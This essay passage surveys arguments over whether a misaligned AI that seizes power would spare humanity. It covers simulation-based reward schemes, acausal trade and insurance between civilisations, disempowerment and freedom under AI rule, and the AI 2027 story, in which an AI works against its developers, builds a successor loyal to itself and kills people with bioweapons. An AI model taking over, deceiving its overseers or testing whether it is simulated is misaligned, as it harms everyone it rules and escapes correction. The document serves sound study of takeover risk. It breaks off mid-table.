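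In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI takes over. To earn a reward, it must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own program so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it is clever enough to work out whether its world is a simulation. If it meets these conditions, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. Otherwise, they stop it and give it at most a computer to run on.

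A misaligned AI that takes over the real world cannot tell its situation from a simulated one, so it has to choose one policy for both. Let q be the chance that it is in a simulation of this kind, and suppose it simply wants as many planets as possible. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and gives up one, the Earth, if it is not. Sparing people therefore pays if

10q > 1 − q,

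which means that q must be more than 1/11, or about 9%.

The AI is then free to expand into space. As it does, it will grow more confident that its world is real, because nobody would bother to simulate so much of a universe. But by then it will have made itself unable to harm people.

Matolcsi would personally give ten planets to an AI that left people alone, though he says the number is made up. He would give fewer to one that killed many people during the takeover, and two to one that kept only some people alive in freedom or saved everyone only as uploads.

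The AI's main loss, however, would come from delay. A month's delay would lose it about 17 billion stars, which ten planets would not make up for. Matolcsi suggests offering such an AI much more than it expects to lose. If the reward is k times the loss, the break-even chance of reward is 1/(k + 1). A tenfold reward makes this 1/11, whatever the size of the loss, and a hundredfold reward lowers it to just under 1%.

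### What the rescuers would have to pay

Matolcsi thinks people would readily devote one part in ten million of their resources to such payments. That is enough to pay about 590 simulated AIs ten times what each would lose from a month's delay. He adds that if the universe were divided equally among everyone now alive, eighty people could contribute one part in a hundred million of it by giving up their whole shares.

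In the comments on Matolcsi's essay, Soares objected that the number of simulations does no work in the argument. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all real worlds would not care how often somebody simulated it. It would compare what the successful worlds pay with what the AIs in the failed worlds give up. Let s be the share of worlds where humanity succeeds, r the share of its resources that each successful world pays, and c the share that each ruling AI gives up. If the successful worlds pay only when they predict that the AIs will cooperate, the AIs gain overall when

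s × r > (1 − s) × c.

If humanity succeeds in 10% of worlds and each AI loses 17 parts in a trillion by sparing humans, the humans in each successful world have to give a little over 150 parts in a trillion. Simulating twice as many AIs and giving each half as much leaves r unchanged.

Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that reasons this way, but he doubts that the first AI to take over will necessarily do so. Some AIs might not be swayed by a bargain with strangers but might respond to the thought that they are probably in a simulation. Using many simulations would add little to the total resources needed, because most of the resources go to the rewards, which can be divided among the simulations. The rescuers might also need simulations to find out which AIs would cooperate.

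### How many histories go well

On the many-worlds reading of quantum physics, history keeps splitting into branches, each with a weight that works like a probability. Humans in a successful branch might want to rescue people in a failed one, but Soares doubts they would have enough resources. Under the formula, the resources required rise steeply as success becomes rarer.

He points out that a 20% chance of success, as we judge it today, does not mean that humanity succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from today. Our uncertainty may be about facts that are the same in nearly all of them, such as how hard it is to build an AI that shares our aims. Similarly, he says, we might think there is more than a one in a billion chance that something can travel faster than light, but we don't conclude that one photon in every billion does.

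Suppose that humanity is 75 coincidences away from success, each with even odds. The successful branches then have a combined weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. With 10²¹ stars in the reachable universe, everything the survivors own is worth about a fortieth of a star to an AI in a failed branch. In that case, Soares was right that the survivors would struggle to buy a single star.

A fortieth of a star contains as much matter as almost 9,000 Earths, so the survivors could compensate the AI for the planet itself, but they would fall far short of compensating it for a month's delay. To cover the delay, they could be at most 35 coincidences away from us if they gave everything they had, or at most 15 if they gave a millionth of it.

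Matolcsi replies that the successful branches could have split off 200 years ago rather than today, as long as the people in them would still think of making such an offer. Soares argues that survivors whose history split from ours recently would care about us most, but there would be hardly any of them, while those whose history split off long ago would be more numerous but would also have a vast number of other doomed populations to save.

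Matolcsi also thinks that the near future is too chaotic for the probability to be as low as 2⁻⁷⁵. For instance, a war over Taiwan could halt chip production within five years. He adds that if chance events made so little difference, Soares's work on AI safety would make little difference either, and Soares would do more good by buying malaria nets.

Greenblatt made this argument more precise. Which children are born depends partly on quantum chance. If Soares's existence lowers the risk of takeover by even one in ten billion, a chance event around the time of his conception changed the odds by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough to save the Earth if they started 50 years ago, since many different people would then have been born. But he guessed that if the Earth is doomed, saving it now would take more than 75.

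Greenblatt's argument is a good reason to reject 2⁻⁷⁵ for branches that split off decades ago, but it doesn't show that success is common enough for an easy trade. If only one branch in ten billion succeeded, the survivors would have to trade about a sixth of everything they owned for a month's delay. Greenblatt called odds like these rough for trade.

### Insurance between civilisations

Rescuers could include aliens as well as humans in other branches. Greenblatt suggested that many civilisations, most of them alien, could in effect insure one another against AI takeover. Before learning how well it will handle AI, each would want a policy under which civilisations that keep control of their AIs reward other civilisations' AIs for sparing their makers. Each civilisation that later keeps control would then follow the policy, knowing that it would have wanted the others to do the same.

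In his example, three planets each face an independent 50% chance of AI takeover, and their inhabitants would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. Insurance raises each population's chance of survival from 50% to 87.5%, because everyone survives unless AIs take over all three planets.

Soares doubted that competent civilisations would want us in the insurance pool. He compared us to a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumour. Nobody would join a cancer insurance scheme with him, though he may get charity. Greenblatt answered that people would want to sign up at the age of ten, before any of them knew who would smoke. He also argued that the other members wouldn't have to be more competent than us, because the pool could consist of civilisations that all looked about as likely to fail as ours.

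Even if few civilisations kept control of their AI, they would have enough resources to compensate the other civilisations' AIs. If one civilisation in a thousand kept control, it would have to compensate 999 AIs. At 17 parts in a trillion of its resources per AI, the total would be about 17 parts in a billion.

The scheme fails if almost no civilisation at roughly our level of competence can build a safe superintelligence, because almost none would then be able to reward the AI. Soares thinks there is a decent chance of this. Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of such civilisations would lose control, even if the problem turned out to be hard. They disagree about how much luck and local history affect the outcome, and we have no other civilisation to compare with ours.

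### Rescuers who don't know what the AI wants

Soares also argued that distant rescuers would not know which AI had killed their counterparts, or whether it wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks. If they divided their rewards among every goal they could think of, each AI might get very little.

Matolcsi answers that each group of rescuers could choose a goal at random, in proportion to how often AIs have it. If misaligned AIs have a thousand equally common goals, AIs with the goal of making paperclips control a thousandth of the failed worlds, and rescuers in a thousandth of the successful worlds reward them with paperclips. The ratio between these two groups of worlds is the same as if every AI had that goal, so the variety of goals doesn't increase how much the rescuers must offer.

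Soares first replied that the rescuers could not divide their payments correctly among possible AIs, and would waste most of them on AIs that seemed plausible but never existed. He compared this to gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a chamber and has since spread out. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of its particles today, but very hard to describe one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards.

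Soares withdrew this objection after Matolcsi offered him a bet and they discussed it in private. A real AI can't tell whether it is one of the plausible invented ones, so it has the same reason to cooperate as they do. Soares also accepted that rescuers could avoid the guesswork by watching for real alien species about to lose control of an AI. He concluded that the scheme amounts to a sale to aliens. He still expected most of these buyers to act on their own whims, but conceded that a non-negligible share would act out of a sense of obligation.

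### Simulators who want something else

A simulated AI would also have to guess what its simulators wanted. Soares saw no particular reason to think they would reward kindness to humans. They might instead reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for something arbitrary, such as making corkscrews.

We can add such simulators to the earlier calculation. Let a be the chance that the AI is in a simulation where sparing people earns it ten planets, and b the chance that it is in one where destroying them does. Sparing people then pays if

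10(a − b) > 1 − a − b.

If a is 20% and b is 5%, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 0.75, so the AI spares people. If a and b are equal, it never spares them. Simulators who want corkscrews matter less, because the AI could make corkscrews on another planet and leave Earth alone. The argument fails only if simulators who want people dead are nearly as likely as those who want them alive, or if the AI is too uncertain about simulators to favour either.

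Matolcsi thinks successful humans are the most obvious candidates for running such a simulation, since they have a special reason to simulate this moment in history. One commenter replied that other species could have similar reasons, so anyone who accepts the argument should start being kinder to crows now, in case the descendants of crows rule the universe in some other history and might reward us for it. Matolcsi thinks the case for crows is weaker, because no crow ever feared that primates would win and wished for a way to protect its family.

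Another commenter suggested that a victorious AI could also run simulations, imitating its own early days so many times that a young AI would expect to be in one of those imitations and would feel free to do as it liked. If AIs win in 99 worlds out of 100, they have 99 times as many resources for this as the human survivors do. Matolcsi replies that simulations take few resources compared with the reward. Some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth. An AI that values all planets equally would lose by giving up many for the right to destroy one, so it would have trouble offering more than they do.

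### Whether the survivors would pay

All this assumes that a successful civilisation would want to spend resources rescuing people in worlds that failed. Someone who wants to maximise total happiness would probably refuse to give up ten planets to save one, because the ten could support more people. Soares guessed that one large universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones. A reader of his essay disagreed and would gladly choose a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including loved ones, over a 1% chance of any outcome, however good.

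The survivors don't all have to agree to reward the AI, since a small minority could provide enough resources. But even survivors who cared about the victims might find a better use for those resources. They could recreate people who resembled those killed in other worlds and let them live in the survivors' own universe, without having to reward an AI. Matolcsi wants to save the people who are about to die rather than make more people like them. Many people would share his preference now, but it might weaken after a million years of safety.

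Matolcsi therefore proposed committing to the plan in advance. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (one of the logical decision theories), replied that nothing we do today could bind our descendants. A child might vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, but the adult would ignore the vow. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult might well honour it if it covered only a hundred-millionth of the fortune, or $10 out of $1 billion.

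Dai thought the comparison failed because money matters less to people the more of it they have. To someone who valued every star equally, a hundred-millionth of the universe would be a great deal to give up. Another commenter pointed out that a young AI would not know whether the survivors would keep their word. If it thought there was a 50% chance they would, the expected reward would fall by half, but a larger offer could make up for that.

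The underlying philosophical disagreement is about whether a rational agent would pay for a rescue once it is safe. In a standard example, a driver who can predict people's behaviour perfectly finds a traveller stranded in the desert. The driver will take the traveller to town only if the traveller will then withdraw money from a cash machine and pay. By then the traveller is already safe and can only lose by paying, but the driver would have left behind anyone who was going to refuse.

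Soares would pay, because when he imagines refusing, he imagines having died in the desert. Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter, cares only about the world that turns out to be real. He agrees that the traveller would want to commit to paying beforehand, but says they would be better off keeping the money once they reach the machine. Dai found it puzzling that an earlier self would want to overrule a later self who knows more. Even so, he no longer fully endorses his own theory, though he knows of no better one.

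A civilisation that has survived its own AI is already safe when it decides whether to pay for the rescue of others, like the traveller at the cash machine. If it reasons as DiGiovanni does, it has no selfish reason to pay, and the insurance scheme depends on charity. If it reasons as Soares does, it may pay anyway. We don't know how our descendants would reason, let alone aliens, so an AI would have to guess about them too.

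Other commenters warned against making firm promises, because strangers could use the same kind of reasoning for blackmail. Matolcsi accepted this and promised only that, if humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening this period was and support the plan unless someone has found a serious new objection to it.

### Whether the AI would go along

An AI could also ignore the argument. Matolcsi considers this a serious possibility, since some people are shrewd in practical politics but would never give up anything real because of speculation about simulators. One commenter objected that humans are confused about such questions and are assuming that an AI will be confused in the same way. Another recalled particle physics before 2012, when theorists wrote thousands of papers about new particles they expected to find alongside the Higgs boson, but experiments found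 only the Higgs.

The AI might also work out that its world is real. Soares suggested that it could check things that a simulator would find hard to fake, such as how the world's stock markets respond to a superintelligence's trades, or solve problems that need an enormous amount of computing. But he was answering people who hoped to fool an AI with present-day computers. A civilisation that ruled billions of galaxies could build much more convincing simulations, and might also interfere with the AI's reasoning, although Matolcsi is unsure whether that would be ethical.

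A further difficulty is that the AI has to accept most of the delay soon after the takeover, when it is still bad at predicting what distant civilisations would do. If it waited until it could predict them better, it could still kill people then and take back the Earth and its sunlight, but it could not recover the lost time. This favours Matolcsi's simulations over a pure trade, because an AI that can't yet predict distant civilisations may still worry about being in a simulation. The timing problem also explains why he requires the AI to change its own program early.

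Some AIs might want to do things so terrible that no decent civilisation would give them ten planets for the purpose. Matolcsi hopes the two sides could often agree on a substitute. For example, an AI that loved hunting foxes might accept thirty planets stocked with robot foxes that couldn't feel anything. With other AIs, there might be no acceptable deal.

An AI that cared mainly about its own survival seems easier to influence. Matolcsi proposes guaranteeing its survival if it hands power to a new AI that shares human values, giving it a 50% chance if it only spares people, and giving it at most a 25% chance if it harms them needlessly. But if such an AI gives in to anyone who might be simulating it, others could make competing offers. Greenblatt expects them to keep raising their offers until humans have no special advantage.

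These rewards would do little to protect people during the takeover. Matolcsi concedes that an AI might use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chance of winning. A reward of ten planets is worth very little to the AI compared with even a tiny change in its chance of ruling 10²¹ stars.

### Payers that don't need simulations

An AI that doubted it was in a simulation might still expect to meet aliens as it spread through space, and some of them might want humans alive and be willing to pay for them. Soares considers this a more natural hope than a bargain with other branches, but he expects the AI to save only records of people's brains to sell. Living people would be better protected if buyers paid more for them than for records.

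Greenblatt roughly estimated what buyers throughout the universe and beyond might offer. If evolved species control 1% of all resources and spend a millionth of that on rescuing others, the total is one hundred-millionth of all resources. That is nearly 600 times what the AI would lose from a month's delay. Soares doubted that these species would spend that much on saving strangers rather than creatures more like themselves. Other buyers who want humans for something unpleasant might also outbid them.

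An AI would have to be very patient to wait for such a sale. If the nearest expanding civilisation is at least 100 million light years away, as Matolcsi estimates, it and the AI could not meet for some 50 million years, even if both expanded at close to the speed of light. An AI that discounted the future by even a millionth of 1% a year would value the payment at about 60% of its eventual size.

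In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld proposed another form of cooperation, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason much as you do but want different things. If you decide to help others get what they want, your decision is evidence that those agents will do the same, even though it can't cause them to.

Suppose that an AI would lose 1 unit of value by sparing people, and that a thousand distant agents could each do it a favour worth 10 units. The AI gains on average if its decision to spare people raises the chance of each agent doing the favour by more than one in 10,000. This requires the AI to treat its own choices as evidence about what strangers will do, which an agent following causal decision theory wouldn't do when deciding how to act. The AI doesn't have to simulate anyone or identify a particular trading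 partner.

The AI would also have to conclude that those strangers want it to spare its makers. This is plausible if many of them are evolved beings who fear their own AIs. If most of them are AIs that took over from their makers, they may have no interest in humans, and the AI could please them better by making something else.

One commenter on Matolcsi's essay gave a 30% chance that some kind of insurance trade would save humanity if it would not otherwise survive a misaligned AI to any substantial extent. The commenter added 15% for something like evidential cooperation and 10% for other similar schemes. These are personal guesses about mechanisms nobody has observed, so they are better evidence that a thoughtful person can take the idea seriously than of how likely it is to work.

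Bostrom's 2024 paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* considers the possibility that very powerful beings already exist and have developed shared norms. These beings, which he calls the cosmic host, might be alien civilisations, simulators or superintelligences elsewhere in a multiverse. He argues that we have both moral and practical reasons to build AIs that would respect those norms.

A misaligned AI could have practical reasons to spare humans. It would rule the Earth, but it might be young and weak compared with other agents it would eventually meet. If those agents treated newcomers according to how the newcomers had treated weaker beings, killing humans could damage the AI's reputation for a very long time. Sparing humans would take so few resources that even a slight chance of such a penalty could be reason enough to do it.

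This depends on what the norms are. Powerful civilisations might protect weaker species, or they might care only that newcomers keep agreements and don't start wars. If most of these civilisations began by replacing their own makers, they would have little reason to punish another AI for doing the same.

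## Living on without power

An AI that spared people, for whatever reason, would still rule them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a slower route to disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which nobody seizes power but economies, cultures and states gradually stop serving human preferences.

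### How much people might keep

Under the most limited proposals, humans would live much like animals in a zoo. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we were lucky, computers that had taken control might keep us as pets. People in Greenblatt's shelter on a ruined Earth would live in much the same way. An AI that wanted only living examples of the species might keep a few thousand people in an enclosure.

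In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales describes a future in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AIs use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. A more generous version gives people one of the billions of galaxies within reach. An average galaxy would hold about 50 billion stars, or six for every person now alive. An AI that valued all stars equally would lose about as much by giving this galaxy away as by delaying its expansion into space by three months. It might still refuse for security reasons, because people with a galaxy would be harder to watch than people on one planet and could use their stars to build a rival AI.

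*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that a comfortable life without power is a likely result of AI development on its present course. A superintelligence would be limited by matter and energy, not technology, so it could make people's lives about as good as their share of resources allowed. An AI with no use for people would also gain nothing by treating them badly. The essay assumes that AIs would care about humans at least slightly, just as most people would save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if they could do so safely and with almost no effort.

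Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone's death is overwhelmingly more likely than survival. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they add that most scenarios in which people survive would still be catastrophes. They compare these scenarios to drinking poison and surviving, thanks to a brilliant doctor, but paralysed from the neck down.

### Three ways to lose power

Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means that AIs have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach doesn't disempower the players, because they consent to the coach's power and the coach uses it for their benefit. Incapacitation means that AIs undermine people's ability to build good lives, for instance by depriving them of food, shelter or friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses influence over how civilisation develops. People who flourished on Earth while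 AIs ran the galaxy would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

Bales thinks AIs can gain power without people losing it, because the power to achieve things is different from power over people. The standard argument for power-seeking concerns the first kind, which an AI gets from money or technology. A researcher who cures cancer gains this kind of power and also gives other people more of it. Only illegitimate power over people necessarily disempowers someone.

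Bales finds two better arguments. In the first, AIs seek power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. This requires AIs strong enough to control people but weak enough to need or fear them, a range he calls the Goldilocks zone. The argument is strongest if force also works better than trade. It may not, since people could retaliate with their own AIs or ally with a rival AI.

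In the second argument, AIs disempower people by taking resources or changing the world, even if people are neither useful nor dangerous. This is most likely if some AIs have broad goals. A stock-trading AI that wants as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how it gets it, has a broad goal, while one that only wants to give good advice on a single trade within the next minute has a narrow goal. Bales considers it an open question whether AIs will have broad goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, expect that they will, because developers have strong incentives to build such AIs. Bales suggests that even with narrow goals, many AIs with modest needs could together strip people of resources, as locusts strip a field.

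He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one accepts Bostrom and Yudkowsky's assumptions, but considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

If a takeover has already happened, several of Bales's doubts no longer apply. It doesn't matter whether trade would have served the AIs better than force, and people have no say in civilisation except where the AIs allow it. But it remains open whether people can still build good lives and how closely the AIs would control them. Bales notes that an AI might dominate people only while it was in the Goldilocks zone and then leave them alone, particularly if its goals were narrow.

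### What a comfortable life would lack

The essay *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) points out that almost everyone already lives without much power over the world, so rule by AIs might make little practical difference to most people. It discusses a gradual loss of influence, but the same could be true of survivors whom an AI left in peace.

The comparison leaves out what people can do together. A single voter rarely decides an election, but voters as a group can dismiss a government, and even a dictator depends on soldiers and workers who might stop obeying. Human rulers also need the same air and water as their subjects. Survivors of a takeover would have none of these protections.

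Survivors might still control much of their own lives. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. Survivors might decide what to plant, whom to marry and how to run their towns, but not whether their grandchildren could settle another planet.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns that people who let an AI choose their meals, partners and jobs would become "happy slaves" whose lives had lost any coherent meaning. This is a good objection to an AI that manages people closely, but a weaker one to an AI that takes the galaxy and leaves people to run their own affairs. Even that AI would probably forbid them to build another superintelligence. Bales compares such a rule to existing restrictions on dangerous technologies, but warns that an AI with very broad goals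 might see even minor human interference as a threat and impose much more repressive rules.

Some losses would remain however well the AI treated people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that people with a small, fixed share of matter could never grow into minds as powerful as the ruling AIs. Once the stars had burned out and resources were running low, their civilisation would also have to shrink or end sooner than it would with a larger share. These losses might matter little to someone who wanted a long and happy life on Earth, but a great deal to someone who hoped humanity would become something greater.

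### Freedom under a kind ruler

Philosophers disagree about whether people would be free under a ruler that never interfered with them. In what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free if nobody obstructs them. *Digital Domination* (2025) contrasts this with republican liberty, in which people are unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that power is never used.

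The philosopher Philip Pettit developed the modern form of this idea. He says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary, roughly, if the people affected have no control over it. A rider who lets a bridled horse wander where it likes still dominates the horse, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time.

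Sparrow applies this to a friendly superintelligence. He argues that people would be safe from it only because it didn't want to hurt them, and that "the pets of kind owners are still pets." Even asking people what they wanted and then doing it would not be enough, because they couldn't check the AI's power by overthrowing it, as citizens ultimately can with a government. Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test of whether people can look each other in the eye as equals. People under a superintelligence would fail it because they would have reason to flatter the AI and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction.

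Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning applies to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere in our choices in ways we couldn't control, and we couldn't overthrow God either. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that God doesn't exist. People who want God to exist must reject one of the argument's premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the claim that we should want to be completely free.

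To support this, Luck imagines that people become corrupted by luxury and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their way of life. In one version, their AI cannot act against their interests, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against their interests and stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates people. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as possible under a ruler that interferes only when it is right to do so. He compares this to parenting, in which adults need some unchecked power over children to care for them properly.

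Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be such a ruler. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, call his approach highly problematic if we understand how the AI works, and even more so if we don't. People would have even less reason to trust an AI after a takeover. It might have spared them because they took up few resources or because it hoped aliens would give it something in exchange for them, and neither motive would stop it from interfering when it shouldn't. Luck gives a good reason to think domination is not always bad, but his argument would reassure people only if the AI that seized power also happened to have excellent moral judgement.

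An AI could reduce its domination of people by limiting itself. Sparrow thinks people would keep their freedom if a friendly AI could not act against their interests, though he doubts humans could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Under Matolcsi's simulation proposal, the AI would impose a similar limit on itself. Survivors would then be freer than pets, even if they still had no say in what happened beyond the Earth.

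### Why people might never regain power

A human dictator's rule can weaken when he grows old or when his heirs and generals turn on one another. A superintelligence would not age, and it could keep copies of itself in many places, so people could not end its rule by destroying one machine. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that people could never regain control of a misaligned superintelligence or change its goals. The AI would protect those goals because a future version with different goals would work against its current ones. It would also have reason to stop anyone from building a rival.

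Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a hostile superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult. They think the superintelligence could persuade people to leave it switched on, and that the only chance to stop it would be before it became superintelligent.

Survivors might have a better chance if several AIs shared power, because one of them might want human allies. But if people's help was worth little, the winner would have little reason to reward them. Survivors might also have kept some powerful weapons. Bales suggests that if people could still retaliate after an attack, even a selfish AI might decide the Earth was not worth the risk. Such weapons could help people keep their planet, but would give them little influence over an AI that had spread to other stars. An AI with a narrow goal might finish its work and stop caring who ruled.

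Calling human disempowerment "permanent" is a strong claim if it means millions of years. If an AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing power each year, it would have about a 37% chance of keeping power for 1,000 years and less than a one-in-20,000 chance of keeping it for 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about seven in ten million. A superintelligence with copies around many stars might manage this. Even if it lost power, people might not regain it, because the most likely successor would be another AI.

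### Whether survivors would stay safe

Stable AI goals could keep people alive as well as out of power. If an AI spared people because it cared about them slightly, they would be safe from it for as long as its goals stayed the same. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that this slight care could last indefinitely if AIs prevented unwanted changes to their own values and those of all their descendants. Competition might make that hard. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an AI that starts out aligned may not stay that way, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

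Small risks would accumulate here too. If there were a 1% chance every thousand years that the ruling AIs would stop caring about people and let them die, humanity would have only an even chance of surviving for 69,000 years. Survivors might therefore have mixed feelings about a change of ruler. It could let them regain some power, but the new ruler might have no reason to spare them.

AIs' concern for people could vary widely and still leave people alive with little influence over the future. One commenter on the essay called this balance very fragile, arguing that people would die out if AIs valued them a little less, and that AIs would share real power with people if they valued them a little more. But an AI that gave people 1% of the reachable universe would give up almost 600 million times as much as one that only delayed its expansion by a month for their sake, and it would still control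 the other 99%.

People would be less safe if the AI had spared them only for their work, which machines might take over, or to earn a reward. If it expected aliens to pay for living humans, it might lose interest in them once it was paid, unless the buyers took the people with them or made their continued safety a condition of the deal.

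## People kept as brain scans, records or simulations

People in a shelter need air, food and room, and they might still cause trouble. An AI could avoid these problems and still keep something of humanity by storing information about people and letting their bodies die.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The best-known account of this outcome is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional story about the arrival of superhuman AI, with two endings. In the race ending, an American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it anyway. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By 2028, Agent-5 is directing the construction of robot factories. In 2029, the United States and China agree to replace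 their rival AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both countries, but the two AIs have designed it to serve themselves.

For a while, there are cures for most diseases and almost everyone has a luxurious basic income. Consensus-1 is in no hurry, because it cares more about being certain of winning than about winning soon. In early 2030, when its factories have filled the zones set aside for them, it builds around people for about three months, then decides that they are too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few who were in bunkers or submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

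In the story, data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth by 2035. Bioengineered creatures, about as different from humans as corgis are from wolves, sit in office-like rooms all day, reading reports of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything. This satisfies some of the drives that Agent-4 acquired in training. The scans, which nobody revives, sit in a memory bank with the genomes of animals and plants.

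In a note to this passage, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that because of the scanning, arguably only a few people actually died, and they repeat the word "arguably". Two details in the story make this doubtful. Consensus-1 kills people before scanning them, and brain tissue starts to break down soon after blood stops flowing, so the robots would have to reach billions of bodies very quickly. The AI also has little reason to revive anyone, since Agent-4 cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about insects' preferences.

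The published revisions mostly concern dates. When the story came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI but gave it less than even odds of arriving by then. By January 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds of AGI by December 2030 and Lifland by January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They later moved some dates earlier. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that makes human programmers unnecessary moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving at about 70% to 90% of the story's pace.

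In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, and said that many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote *AI 2027*. He thought an AI could easily move people somewhere like Antarctica while it boiled the oceans. But he suggested that it might find human bodies annoying or slightly risky, and therefore kill people and scan their brains.

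### What an AI might keep

The least an AI could keep is humanity's books, films and genomes. These might let it recreate the species or study human culture, but they would not bring back any particular person. An AI could grow a twin of a dead woman from her genome, but the twin would have none of her memories. Her diary would not help much either, because it contains far less information than her brain did. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) considers a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make something up.

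A static brain scan records the structure of a person's brain. If it is detailed enough, it might contain that person's memories and character, but the person experiences nothing while it is in storage.

A scan becomes an upload only when somebody runs it. Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces a brain's internal workings at some chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. A model that only produces the same outputs is a simulation. The diary-trained model is a simulation in this sense, however convincing it sounds.

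An AI could also make new simulated people who are not copies of anyone. There might be many of them, and they might be happy, even if no one alive at the time of the takeover survived. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research thinks that if an AI that took over still had some goal to do with people, that goal would nearly always lead it to simulate low-quality humans who praised its work around the clock. These would be a software version of the office creatures in *AI 2027*.

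The AI's motive would affect whether it kept scans, records or simulations of people. One motive is insurance: an AI that was unsure what it would want in a million years might store everything it could, because it could delete a scan later but could never recover one it had failed to make. This is a reason to keep records and scans, but not to run the scans as simulations.

Another motive is knowledge. Humanity would be the AI's only example of an evolved species that built a technological civilisation. If the AI expected to meet others, it might want to know how such creatures bargain, bear grudges and respond to threats. It could learn some of this by experimenting on uploads, but a few thousand might be enough, and this motive would give it no reason to treat them well. It might not need uploads at all. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations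 would probably reveal little about human values that researchers could not learn more easily from living people and language models. The essay also argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work, so an AI would have little reason to run uploads as workers.

An AI that hoped to sell humans to aliens could offer them as brain scans, which can be stored indefinitely and never rebel. It would need to run the scans only if the buyers wanted proof that they worked.

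Goodwill is the only motive that favours running uploads for their own sake, but even a lot of it might not protect people's bodies. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people only as uploads would take about a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources, or possibly less. Keeping them physically alive would take about 17 trillionths if it delayed the AI's expansion by a month. An AI that thought uploads were just as good as living people would therefore upload everyone, however much it cared about them. An AI would keep people's bodies alive only if it thought doing so was worth at least another 16 trillionths of its eventual resources. Most people would care enormously about keeping their bodies, so it matters a lot whether the AI takes their wishes into account.

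### How much storage eight billion people would need

In 2025, more than 100 scientists finished mapping a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, a project that produced 1.6 petabytes of data, as The New York Times (2025) reported. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.) A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so a record in the same detail would take

1.2 million × 1.6 petabytes ≈ 1.9 million petabytes,

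and 8 billion of them would take about 1.5 × 10³¹ bytes.

Most of this is raw images, which an AI could discard once it had worked out what they showed. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another through about a hundred trillion connections called synapses. Recording which neuron a synapse leads to takes 37 bits. If the AI used 10 bytes per synapse, to leave room for its strength and type, a whole brain would fit into one petabyte, or fifty 20-terabyte hard drives.

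The table shows how much carbon the AI would need to store these records at a million atoms per bit. This is a generous allowance, since DNA uses fewer than a hundred.

| What the AI stores | Per person | For 8 billion people | Carbon needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | 0.75 gigabytes | 6 × 10¹⁸ bytes | About 1 kilogram |
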